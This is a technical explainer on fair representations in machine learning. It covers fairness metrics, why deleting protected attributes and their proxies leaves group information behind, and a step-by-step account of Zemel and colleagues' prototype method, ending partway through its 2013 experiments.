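# Fair representations: hiding protected attributes before classification, and why unfairness can remain

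## What a fair representation is meant to do

A fair representation is a version of people's data transformed so that a classifier trained on it cannot tell which protected group a person belongs to. Lenders, employers, universities and courts use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, an interview, a place or parole. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how such models end up treating groups differently and what can be done about it. Fair representations are one of the field's older methods, developed between about 2011 and 2013. They are attractive because they correct the data, so nobody has to repair each model separately.

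### A loan decision and its notation

Suppose a bank knows each loan applicant's income, past repayments, postcode and years in their present job. These are the features, X. The bank wants to predict whether the applicant would repay, an outcome Y that is 1 if they would and 0 if not. A classifier, a rule that a learning algorithm has fitted to past cases, turns the features into a decision, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), which is 1 for approval. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race, sex or age that should not drive the decision. For simplicity, A is either 0 or 1 here.

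Ordinarily the bank trains its classifier on X. With a fair representation, a function known as the encoder first turns X into new data, Z, and the bank trains on Z alone. Z may be a category, or a row of numbers with no plain meaning. Any model that someone later trains on Z, for whatever purpose, is a downstream classifier. (Published papers use other letters. S is common for the protected attribute, and a few authors write Z for it.)

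Y needs some caution because it is whatever outcome somebody managed to record. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) uses credit data from the US Federal Reserve in which a bad outcome means a payment 90 days late on at least one account, a public record item or a new collection-agency account, which is narrower than being a bad borrower. A lender can also observe repayment only by people it lends to, a difficulty that Kilbertus (2021) treats at length in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*. With those reservations, "qualified" will mean Y = 1 from here on.

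### Measuring fairness between groups

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply. In group 0, 600 of them would repay; in group 1, 400 would. The share of a group whose true outcome is positive is its base rate:

P(Y = 1 | A = a)

Here the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4. Much of the trouble later on comes from their being unequal.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate:

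P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

If the bank approves 500 people from each group, parity holds. If it approves 500 from group 0 and 400 from group 1, the demographic parity gap, which is the absolute difference between the two approval rates, is 0.1. Some people prefer the ratio of the rates, here 0.8, which is exactly the threshold in the "80 percent rule" that US regulators apply to hiring rates. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites that rule and New York City's law on automated hiring tools as evidence that group measures matter in practice.

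Equalized odds takes the true outcome into account. Among people with the same Y, both groups must receive the positive decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

A bank meets this standard if, in each group, it approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. But it then approves 560 people from group 0 and 440 from group 1, so it misses demographic parity by 12 percentage points.

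Both are statements about averages. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people be treated similarly, given an agreed measure of how similar two people are for the task.

Demographic parity and equalized odds describe decisions. For representations one needs a way to say how different two groups look in Z, before anybody has decided anything. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. When Z takes separate values it comes to

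TV = ½ Σ<sub>z</sub> |P(Z = z | A = 0) − P(Z = z | A = 1)|

and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Let Z have the values low, middle and high, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in group 0 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in group 1. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.2. The event behind that figure is easy to find: a bank that turned away everyone marked "low" would reject group 1 at a rate 20 points higher.

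Mutual information measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A:

I(A; Z) = H(A) + H(Z) − H(A, Z)

where H, the entropy, is the average uncertainty of a variable in bits. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. With two groups of equal size, a Z that simply copied A would carry 1 bit. The low-middle-high example carries about 0.036 bits. That looks like almost nothing, yet it leaves room for a 20-point difference in rejections, which is a reason to be wary of reports that a method has made the mutual information "small".

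### The data owner and the vendor

The method of transforming data before classification comes from a setting in which nobody can ask the bank to build a fairer classifier. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) starts from a newspaper report on x+1, an advertising network that tracked people's browsing, location and shopping and sorted each visitor into one of 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", held people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The credit-card company Capital One then used a visitor's group to choose which card to show and on what terms. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers.

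In the scheme Dwork and colleagues propose, a trusted data owner, here the advertising network, holds the personal data, and a vendor, here Capital One, wants to classify people. The owner doesn't need to know anything about the vendor or trust it. The owner assigns people to categories partly at random, but must give similar people similar odds of being placed in each category. It follows the vendor's commercial preferences as far as this constraint allows. The constraint still holds after the vendor applies any function to the categories. Dwork and colleagues add that if the assignment satisfies exact statistical parity, no later function of the categories can select the protected group at a different rate from other people.

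The scheme had two practical gaps. Someone had to supply the measure of similarity, which is arguably most of the problem, and there was no procedure for people outside the original dataset. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, aims to close both gaps by learning the encoder from data. The encoder has to keep as much information about each person as possible while removing whatever identifies the person's group, and these goals compete. The paper's own encoder assigns people, with probabilities, to a small set of prototypes. An impartial party builds the encoder, and the vendor may only map its output to decisions. The paper claims that anyone with such a representation can "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier" simply by running the algorithm on the cleaned data.

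Later work keeps this division of labour but renames the roles. In *Provably Fair Representations* (2017), a data producer cleans the data and gives a data regulator guarantees about fairness, while a data user learns to make decisions from the cleaned version. The producer does not need the outcomes Y. *FARE* (2022) explicitly separates these responsibilities and requires the producer to ensure that even a consumer who is trying to discriminate cannot. Luo and colleagues define an encoder as ε-fair if the demographic parity gap stays at or below ε for every downstream classifier and every task, including the classifier that an adversary would choose. Kilbertus describes the hope that one could then train any predictor without worrying about introducing unfairness.

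This is more than most fairness methods offer, since it requires neither the vendor's cooperation nor an inspection of the vendor's models. But it depends entirely on one property of Z, which has to hold against every vendor. The vendor must also have no other access to the original features, so the protection no longer applies if a bank joins Z to its own customer files.

### Why independence carries over to every classifier

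In the ideal case the promise has a proof, and a short one. Suppose Z is exactly independent of A, so that Z has the same distribution in both groups. Let a downstream classifier approve an applicant whenever Z falls in some set of values B. Then, for either group a:

1. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Z ∈ B | A = a), because the decision depends only on Z.
2. P(Z ∈ B | A = a) = P(Z ∈ B), because Z is independent of A.
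3. The right-hand side does not contain a, so both groups have the same approval rate.

Demographic parity follows whatever B the vendor chooses, whether it is a linear model, a deep neural network or a rule intended to discriminate. Z has the same distribution in both groups exactly when seeing Z does not change the odds that a person belongs to either group. Barocas and colleagues derive demographic parity from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states that no processing of Z can add information about A. In symbols, I(A; Ŷ) ≤ I(A; Z), so if the right side is zero, the left side must be too.

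*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions. Neither the classifier nor its threshold may use A, so a bank that set a different pass mark for each group would break step 1. The equality applies to the whole population, so the gap in a finite sample will usually differ slightly from zero.

If Z is independent of A among people with the same outcome Y, the same three steps, applied separately to Y = 1 and Y = 0, also yield equalized odds. But this guarantee holds only for that particular Y. An encoder that meets the condition for loan repayment may not meet it for success in a job. The definition of demographic parity does not involve Y, so a producer can aim for it without knowing what the data will be used for, which is probably part of why it has been the usual target.

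Exact independence is easy to achieve alone, since an encoder can map everyone to the same point, but the bank can then do no better than to treat all applicants alike. It is harder to keep Z useful as well, with a finite sample and an encoder that has to be trained. There are also limits in principle. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation fixed in advance can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier on every possible population, and cites the promise of Zemel and colleagues as one that no representation can meet.

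### Before, during or after training

Fair representations are a form of pre-processing, applied before anyone trains a classifier. One can also build the fairness constraint into training or adjust a finished classifier's decisions. Barocas and colleagues compare the three approaches. Intervening during training can give the most accurate classifier for a given constraint, but it requires access to the raw data and the training process, and it usually suits only certain kinds of model. Adjusting decisions afterwards works on any classifier, even one whose workings are secret, but it commonly means setting different thresholds for different groups, which many people object to. Pre-processing is the natural choice when the later uses are many or unknown, but the producer of the representation must decide what to remove before knowing what its users will need.

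### From the ideal case to real encoders

The proof assumes that the representation is exactly independent of the protected attribute, but real encoders only approximate this. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warned in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that downstream users might recover the attribute if their models were more powerful than those used to obscure it. Eight years later, Parikh and colleagues report that most well-known methods still fail to remove the information accurately. We therefore can't assume that any particular encoder hides the group.

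The proof also guarantees only demographic parity, which constrains how many people the bank approves from each group but not which ones. Suppose Z identifies good borrowers in group 0 but is pure noise in group 1. Without ever using A, the bank could approve 500 people from each group and have all 500 repay in group 0 but only about 200 in group 1. Dwork and colleagues described this danger early on, using the example of talented students from two cultures that steer them towards different subjects. Hiding the group completely may therefore not be enough to make the decisions fair.

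## Why deleting the protected attribute and its correlates is not enough

With the simplest encoder, the bank deletes the column for race or sex, perhaps along with the columns most closely correlated with it, and passes on the rest. Many organisations do this, partly for legal reasons. In US law, basing a decision about someone on a protected attribute, or on a stand-in for it, can count as disparate treatment. This is distinct from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule produces very different outcomes for different groups. Deletion is an obvious way to avoid disparate treatment, but it seldom makes the remaining data independent of A, which the proof in the previous section requires.

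### Deleting the attribute itself

Removing A from the inputs is known as fairness through unawareness. It fails when the remaining features contain the same information, a situation called redundant encoding. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, set out the extreme case. Suppose some function g recovers the group exactly from the other features, so that A = g(X). Take any rule f(X, A) that uses the group openly, for instance one with a higher pass mark for women. Then

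f(X, A) = f(X, g(X))

and the right-hand side depends on X alone. The bank could delete A and go on applying the very same rule to every applicant. Nobody has to intend this. If A improved the predictions, g(X) improves them just as much, and a flexible learning algorithm will tend to find it.

We can measure how close real data come to this extreme. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on each of seven datasets popular in fairness research to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

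| Dataset | Protected attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH chest images | sex | 0.998 |
| Adult (census income) | marital status | 0.99 |
| Crime (violent crime rates) | ethnicity | 0.98 |
| Adult (census income) | sex | 0.93 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | skin type | 0.89 |
| German (credit risk) | age | 0.79 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | ethnicity | 0.69 |
| Folktables (employment) | ethnicity | 0.68 |

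In the first four rows, deleting the attribute removes almost none of the information about it. Sometimes another column plainly reveals it, as in the Adult data, where the values of the "relationship" column include "husband" and "wife". The last two rows are much closer to chance, but still well above it.

### Deleting the features that correlate with it

A natural next step is to delete the proxies too. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls this suppression: one removes the protected attribute along with whatever correlates highly with it. Lenders do much the same. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes institutions that keep colour-coded lists of acceptable and unacceptable variables, without clear guidance from regulators on where to draw the line. (Sharma works at the lender Upstart.)

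Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on average across everyone, so it can miss a feature that reveals group membership only for some people. Sharma simulated 10,000 people, a fifth of them in the protected group, and concentrated group members in a narrow band of one feature's values. At the strongest setting, 91% of the people in that band belonged to the group, yet the feature's correlation with A was 0.02. Another feature took the value 1 for only about 1% of people, 92% of whom were group members, and its correlation with A was 0.19. A rule that deletes features with correlations above 0.3 would keep both, and a decision tree could isolate either set of people with one or two splits.

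Sharma proposes judging each feature by the range of its values that best predicts the protected attribute, which catches both of these cases. But this method still examines one feature at a time, and several features combined can predict the protected attribute even when none of them does alone.

In a simple example, we toss two coins for each applicant and record the results as X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. The protected attribute A is the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match.

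| X₁ | X₂ | A | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |

Half of the applicants with X₁ = 0 belong to group 1, and so do half of those with X₁ = 1. X₁ is therefore independent of A, which is stronger than being uncorrelated with it, and by symmetry so is X₂. Screening the features by correlation, mutual information or Sharma's test deletes nothing. Yet the two coins together determine A, and a vendor who approves applicants whose coins differ approves all of group 1 and none of group 0. A linear model on X₁ and X₂ cannot express that rule, but a small decision tree can, as can a linear model with the product added, since A = X₁ + X₂ − 2X₁X₂. *Impossibility results for fair representations* gives an eight-person example of the same pattern, in which a classifier that uses either feature alone cannot violate equalized odds,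 but one that uses both can violate it to the largest possible extent.

Exact exclusive-or patterns are presumably rare in loan files, but large numbers of weak clues to group membership are common. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and 100 yes-or-no features. Each feature equals 1 for 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0, and the features are independent within each group.

1. With a single feature, the best guess is "group 1" when it equals 1 and "group 0" otherwise. This is right 55% of the time. The feature's correlation with A is only 0.1.
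2. Now add up all 100. The sum averages 55 in group 1 and 45 in group 0. Its variance is 100 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 24.75 in both groups, so its standard deviation is about 5.
3. Guess group 1 when the sum is above 50, and toss a coin at exactly 50. The cut-off lies one standard deviation from each group's average, and about 84% of a bell curve falls on the correct side.

Deleting ten of the features barely lowers the accuracy, because the other 90 still give about 83%. With 400 such features, it would be about 98%. Real features overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly as features are added, but the browsing histories in Dwork and colleagues' advertising example probably contain thousands of such clues.

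### An embedding that sorts people by age

Census and survey data show the same accumulation. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (Bingham, Arussy and Aran, 2026) studies embeddings, which are coordinates that an algorithm assigns to people so that similar people lie near each other. Many users assume that these coordinates are neutral because the algorithm has no outcome to predict.

They used a self-organizing map, which begins as a square grid of units, each holding an invented profile with the same features as a real person. For each person in the data, the algorithm finds the unit with the closest profile, then moves that profile and those of its neighbours on the grid a little towards the person's. After enough training, neighbouring units hold similar profiles. Each person then gets three coordinates. Two give the position of the closest unit, and the third gives the distance between the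 person's profile and that unit's.

In a dataset from US census surveys of 1994 and 1995, Bingham and colleagues withheld age and every column whose correlation with age exceeded 0.3 in either direction, as a careful data owner might, before building the map. The strongest remaining correlation was 0.27, but the third coordinate had a rank correlation of 0.83 with age. (Rank correlation compares two orderings, and 1 means they are identical.) The same procedure gave 0.69 for income and 0.43 for capital gains. They also used 22 questions on ethics and morals from the World Values Survey in five countries. No question correlated with age above 0.35, but the third coordinate had rank correlations with age between 0.52 and 0.85.

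Five better-known embedding methods reached at most 0.44, even with the best linear combination of their coordinates. They may still contain more information about age than those scores show. One of them was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The largest version reconstructed the Canadian answers almost perfectly, so any information about age in those answers must still be in its coordinates, though not along one line. The exact figures for the self-organizing map deserve some caution until another team repeats them, because the Canadian map had roughly 194,000 units for 4,018 respondents, which left a lot of room to fit individuals.

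### Repairing each feature in turn

Deleting whole columns is crude, since a column may carry both information about the group and legitimate information about the person. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, keep the column and delete only its dependence on A. Their repair rests on ranks. Write Fₐ(x) for the share of group a with a value of x or less. For a person in group a with value x:

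1. Find the person's rank within their own group, u = Fₐ(x).
2. Look up the value that has this rank in each group, F₀⁻¹(u) and F₁⁻¹(u).
3. Replace x by the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint:

x̄ = ½ [F₀⁻¹(u) + F₁⁻¹(u)]

Feldman and colleagues illustrate their repair with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A man who scored 500 is two standard deviations above the male average, ahead of about 98% of men. A woman at the same rank among women scored 750. The repair gives both of them 625, the midpoint of their scores. After everyone's score is repaired, both groups have an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, so the score no longer helps predict a person's sex. Everyone keeps their rank within their own sex, so an employer can still pick the stronger candidates.

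The data owner needs to know each person's group, because the first step ranks people within their group. The method also needs ordered values, and Feldman and colleagues dropped all unordered categories in their experiments. An owner who finds the drawbacks of a full repair too great can move each value only part of the way. Moving the values halfway changes the man's 500 to 562.5 and the woman's 750 to 687.5.

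The accuracy lost to repair varies widely between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on people with positive outcomes and its accuracy on people with negative outcomes. On the Adult data, a full repair for sex lowered it from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, a full repair for age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

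Their proof that repaired data are fair covers only a single feature. They repair multiple features separately, which doesn't guarantee that the features are fair when combined. In the two-coin example, each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing and the pair still reveals A exactly.

The same problem occurs outside the coin example. A repair that preserves ranks within each group also preserves how the ranks of different features are related within that group, and this relationship can differ between groups. Suppose that after repair, income and savings follow the same bell curve in both groups, but their correlation is 0.9 in group 0 and −0.9 in group 1. A rule that guesses group 0 when a person is above average on both or below average on both, and group 1 otherwise, is right about 86% of the time, even though neither feature alone gives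 any information about the group. By contrast, repairing each feature separately would work for the 100 weak clues, because they are independent of one another within each group. That repair would need some random reassignment, since yes-or-no answers have too many ties to rank.

One response is to repair the features jointly. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) does this with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Joint repair is harder than repairing each feature separately because it requires estimating how all the features vary together in each group.

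### How deletion can make decisions less fair

Unlike in the cases above, deleting a feature can also make decisions less fair than before. *Impossibility results for fair representations* proves that whether a feature helps or harms fairness depends on which other features are available. The result applies when fairness means equalized odds and the vendor wants only the most accurate classifier. For every feature that meets two mild conditions, there is a population and two sets of other features such that adding the feature makes decisions fairer with one set and less fair with the other.

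A small example based on the idea of the proof helps explain this. Each group has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified loan applicants. Using its existing features, the bank can classify nearly everyone correctly, but it cannot distinguish between the members of a cluster, P, which contains 10 qualified people from group 0 and 20 unqualified people, 10 from each group. The most accurate decision is to reject the whole cluster. Another feature, f, would separate the qualified people in P from the unqualified ones.

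Now suppose the existing features are slightly less informative and also leave a second cluster, Q, unsorted. Q holds 10 qualified people from group 1 and 20 unqualified people, again 10 from each group, and f has the same value for everyone in Q. The table gives the share of qualified applicants whom the bank rejects.

| Clusters left unsorted | Without f | With f |
|---|---|---|
| P only | group 0: 10%, group 1: 0% | group 0: 0%, group 1: 0% |
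| P and Q | group 0: 10%, group 1: 10% | group 0: 0%, group 1: 10% |

In the first row, deleting f creates a gap of 10 points. In the second row, deleting f closes a gap, but only by making the bank worse at recognising good borrowers in group 0. This can happen even when f is unrelated to the group. For example, f could equal 1 for the ten qualified people in P and for ten people in each of the other three combinations of group and outcome, chosen from those the bank already classifies correctly. Then f is independent of both group and outcome, and every figure in the table stays the same. So no fixed list of safe and unsafe variables can be right for all of a lender's models.

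Deleting the attribute from the decision while still requiring equal selection rates causes a different kind of harm. Lipton and colleagues studied methods that use A during training to push the classifier towards demographic parity, then produce a group-blind rule, an apparent compromise between the two legal worries. Because the rule does not use information about whether someone is a woman, it can raise women's selection rate only by favouring people who resemble women in their other features.

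One experiment used 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past employers had hired on work experience alone. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tended to have longer hair. An ordinary classifier reproduced the past decisions with 96% accuracy and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. A published method of the kind described above raised that ratio to 105% by rewarding long hair, but accuracy fell to 74%. Several women with more than 12 years' experience lost the job because their hair was short, and some long-haired men with too little experience were hired.

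Lipton and colleagues admit that the hair-length example is a caricature, so they repeated the exercise on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme at a large US university. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates. To imitate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. The other features predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. On the half of the data kept for testing, the group-blind method changed 43 students from admission to rejection. The numbers are small, but five of the 43 were women, whom the method was supposed to help, and all five had features more typical of male applicants. Many of the students who gained a place were men with features more typical of women.

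Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for given selection rates in each group, no group-blind rule is more accurate than ranking people within each group and setting a separate threshold for each. On the admissions data, the group-blind method could not raise women's admission rate above 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds raised it to about 100% of men's while losing less than one additional percentage point of accuracy. On five public datasets, the group-blind method raised the ratio between the groups' selection rates in three and lowered it in two. On the credit-default data, it lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and the ratio from 88% to 85%.

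Separate thresholds use the protected attribute openly, which a lender may not be free to do. Lipton and colleagues reply that a rule which reconstructs sex from hair length should be no less legally suspect than one which reads it from a form. However courts rule on this, the group-blind rule has the defect of reordering people within each group for reasons unrelated to their qualifications, which separate thresholds do not do.

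### Where deletion does work

If the remaining features are jointly independent of A, the proof in the previous section applies and deletion is enough. Such independence is most plausible for a short, carefully chosen list of features.

Deleting a feature also never helps a vendor who wants to discriminate, because any rule that uses only the remaining features was already available before the deletion. *Impossibility results for fair representations* notes that deletion therefore cannot increase the worst unfairness that anyone could produce. The two-cluster example doesn't contradict this, because the vendor there wants accuracy and produces a gap unintentionally.

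Deleting a proxy may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Californian census data, Sharma flagged education as a proxy because the lowest levels of schooling were associated with one racial category. Removing education lowered an income-prediction model's AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887. As an alternative, Sharma kept the column and adjusted each person's value with a correction calculated from the other features. At the settings that noticeably weakened the proxy, the corrected column kept between 51% and 89% of what education had contributed.

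The case for deleting proxies is strongest when the recorded outcomes are biased. Ceccon and colleagues changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative in the training data and left the test data unchanged. They compared the two groups' true positive rates, the share of people with a positive outcome whom the classifier accepts. In the Adult data, where the other features predict sex very well, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when they changed a fifth of the women's positive outcomes, and to 0.55 when they changed them all. In the Folktables data, where proxies for ethnicity are weak, the gap rose only from 0.05 to 0.09.

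Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute, one after another. After each deletion they trained a new classifier to predict the attribute from the remaining features, a check that ordinary correlation screening lacks, and they stopped only when it did no better than chance. As they removed features, biased outcomes had less and less effect on the gap between groups, most clearly in the Adult data. This is because a classifier that can't identify the group can't learn that its members have bad outcomes, so it spreads the error over everybody. Some of that equality comes from levelling down, though, since the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too in Folktables.

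## The prototype method, step by step

Deleting columns and repairing them one at a time both miss information about the protected attribute that several features carry together. Learned Fair Representations (LFR), the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues, transforms all of a person's features at once. It replaces them with a short list of probabilities that describe how closely the person resembles each of a few invented people, called prototypes. Training sets the prototypes so that, on average, the two groups resemble each of them equally.

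### Assigning people to prototypes

Zemel and colleagues call the invented people prototypes. There are K of them, and prototype k is a list of values, vₖ, with one value for each feature, just like an applicant's record x. The encoder measures the distance d(x, vₖ) from the applicant to each prototype and converts the distances into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax:

Mₖ(x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−d(x, v<sub>j</sub>))

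The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the K results add up to 1. Nearer prototypes get larger shares. Suppose there are two prototypes, at distances 1 and 2 from an applicant. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37 and exp(−2) about 0.14, so the applicant's assignments are 0.73 and 0.27. The assignments depend only on the difference between the distances, so someone at distances 11 and 12 gets the same ones, although neither prototype describes that person well.

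Formally, the representation Z is a single prototype drawn at random with these probabilities, but in their experiments Zemel and colleagues gave predictors the whole list of probabilities.

### The three losses

Training looks for prototypes that minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ<sub>z</sub>L<sub>z</sub> + λ<sub>x</sub>L<sub>x</sub> + λ<sub>y</sub>L<sub>y</sub>

The parity loss, L<sub>z</sub>, concerns the protected attribute. Write M̄ₖ⁰ and M̄ₖ¹ for the average assignment to prototype k in group 0 and group 1. Then

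L<sub>z</sub> = Σₖ |M̄ₖ⁰ − M̄ₖ¹|

This is twice the total variation distance between the groups' prototype distributions when each person receives one randomly drawn prototype. It is zero when every prototype has the same average assignment in both groups.

The reconstruction loss, L<sub>x</sub>, penalises the encoder for discarding information. It compares each person's features with a reconstruction from the assignments:

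x̂ₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖvₖ and L<sub>x</sub> = Σₙ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖²

where Mₙₖ is person n's assignment to prototype k. Without this term, the encoder could drop everything unrelated to Y, and the representation would be of little use to a vendor with a different purpose.

For the prediction loss, L<sub>y</sub>, each prototype has a score wₖ between 0 and 1. A person's own score is the average of these, weighted by the assignments:

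sₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖwₖ

L<sub>y</sub> = −Σₙ [yₙ log sₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − sₙ)]

A borrower who would repay adds 0.11 to this loss with a score of 0.9, but 2.3 with a score of 0.1.

Zemel and colleagues fixed λ<sub>x</sub> at 0.01 and tried 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for each of the other two weights, plus 0 for λ<sub>z</sub>. These values seem inconsistent with the printed formulas, which sum the prediction loss over people. With tens of thousands of people, that sum runs into the thousands, while the parity loss can never exceed 2 and so would have little effect. The weights presumably apply to averages over people. Ren and MacKay (2019) write the two losses other than parity as averages in *CSC 411 Lecture 23*, for a University of Toronto course.

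### Separate feature weights and the fitting

The distance formula allows some features to matter more than others:

d(x, vₖ) = Σᵢ αᵢ(xᵢ − vₖᵢ)²

Here i runs over the features, and a larger αᵢ makes differences in feature i count for more. Each group has its own weights because a feature may be much more informative about one group than the other. On census data with sex as the protected attribute, the weights differed most for whether a person had never married, which had a larger weight for women.

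This flexibility requires the encoder to take each person's group as an input, including for every new applicant. A man and a woman with identical features can receive different assignments. The vendor's rule still doesn't use group, but the system as a whole does. A lender that isn't allowed to use the attribute at all would have to give both groups the same weights.

Zemel and colleagues fitted the prototypes, their scores and the feature weights together using L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that repeatedly adjusts all the parameters to lower the loss, using its recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing. They repeated the fit for different values of λ<sub>y</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> and compared the results on validation data kept out of training. According to *Learning Fair Representation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, they also tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes,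 and found that using more improved accuracy but made the results less fair. This is to be expected, because a more detailed description of people can contain more clues to their group.

### Why equal assignments give equal average scores

The parity loss does not mention scores or decisions, but there is a direct link between them. Let group a have Nₐ members.

1. The group's average score is (1/Nₐ) Σₙ Σₖ Mₙₖwₖ, where n runs over its members.
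2. The scores wₖ are the same for everyone, so we can average the assignments first. This gives Σₖ wₖM̄ₖᵃ.
3. If L<sub>z</sub> = 0, then M̄ₖ⁰ = M̄ₖ¹ for every prototype, and the two groups have the same average score.

A parity loss slightly above zero allows only a small gap between the two groups' average scores. Since every wₖ lies between 0 and 1, this gap is at most L<sub>z</sub>/2.

Step 2 works only if the score is linear in the assignments, meaning that it multiplies each assignment by a fixed number and adds up the results. It fails for squares, products and cut-offs, because the average assignment does not determine the average of its square or the share of people above a given value. This restriction is serious because banks normally approve everyone above a cut-off, and equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates under that rule. They would if a bank approved each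 applicant with a probability equal to their score.

### How a cut-off can separate the groups

Suppose there are two prototypes, and the assignments are as follows.

| Group | Share of the group | Assignment to prototype 1 | Assignment to prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | half | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | half | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In group 1, the average assignment to prototype 1 is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, and the average for prototype 2 is also 0.5. Group 0 has the same averages, so the parity loss is zero. Every linear score therefore averages (w₁ + w₂)/2 in both groups.

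If the bank approves everyone whose first assignment is above 0.8, it approves 0% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. It can also work out everybody's group, because only members of group 0 have an assignment of 0.5. With groups of equal size, the assignments therefore contain 1 bit of information about A, the maximum possible.

A single feature is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that feature is income, measured from the average on some suitable scale, with prototypes at −1 and 1 and a feature weight of 1. If everyone in group 0 has an income of 0, and half of group 1 is at −0.55 and half at 0.55, the softmax gives the assignments in the table. The groups have the same average income, but incomes are more spread out in group 1. The parity loss compares only averages, so it doesn't detect the difference in spread. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) pointed out this leak in *The Variational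 Fair Autoencoder*, which was published two years after the original paper and shares two authors with it. Their example was one group whose assignments are always 0 or 1 and another whose assignments lie in between.

### Releasing one sampled prototype

The data owner can close this gap by keeping the assignments secret. For each person, the owner draws one prototype at random, using that person's assignments as the probabilities, and tells the vendor only which prototype was drawn. The expected share of group a that receives prototype k is then M̄ₖᵃ. If the parity loss is zero, these shares are the same in both groups, so Z is independent of A, and the proof for exact independence covers every downstream classifier, including nonlinear ones. In the example, about half of each group receives prototype 1, and a bank that approves those people approves both groups at the same rate.

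The draw has to be random. Suppose the owner instead released each person's most probable prototype, and everyone in group 0 had a probability of 0.51 for prototype 1 and 0.49 for prototype 2. The parity loss would be only 0.02, but all of group 0 would receive prototype 1, compared with half of group 1.

Sampling discards much of the information about a person, since one prototype out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits, whatever their file contained. It also introduces errors. Suppose that, in group 1, the people with assignments of 0.9 and 0.1 would repay and the others would not. The bank could classify the whole group correctly from the assignments, but using a sampled prototype, it gets one person in ten wrong and refuses some good borrowers by chance. Two applicants with identical records can receive different answers, which would be hard to justify to the one who was refused.

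The owner must also draw only once for each person and keep the result. If a vendor could obtain two independent draws for the same applicant, the draws would match 50% of the time in group 0 and 82% of the time in group 1 (0.9² + 0.1²). Many draws would reveal the applicant's assignment probabilities almost exactly, and therefore their group.

### The 2013 experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets.

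| Dataset | People | Features | Outcome | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | good or bad credit | age |
| Adult | 45,222 | 14 | income above $50,000 | sex |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | any days in hospital that year | age over 65 |

The Adult data come from the 1994 US census and are a standard test in fairness research. The full file has 48,842 records (*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, 2019), but many researchers leave out people with missing values, which reduces it to 45,222. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, report that 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would have a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points.

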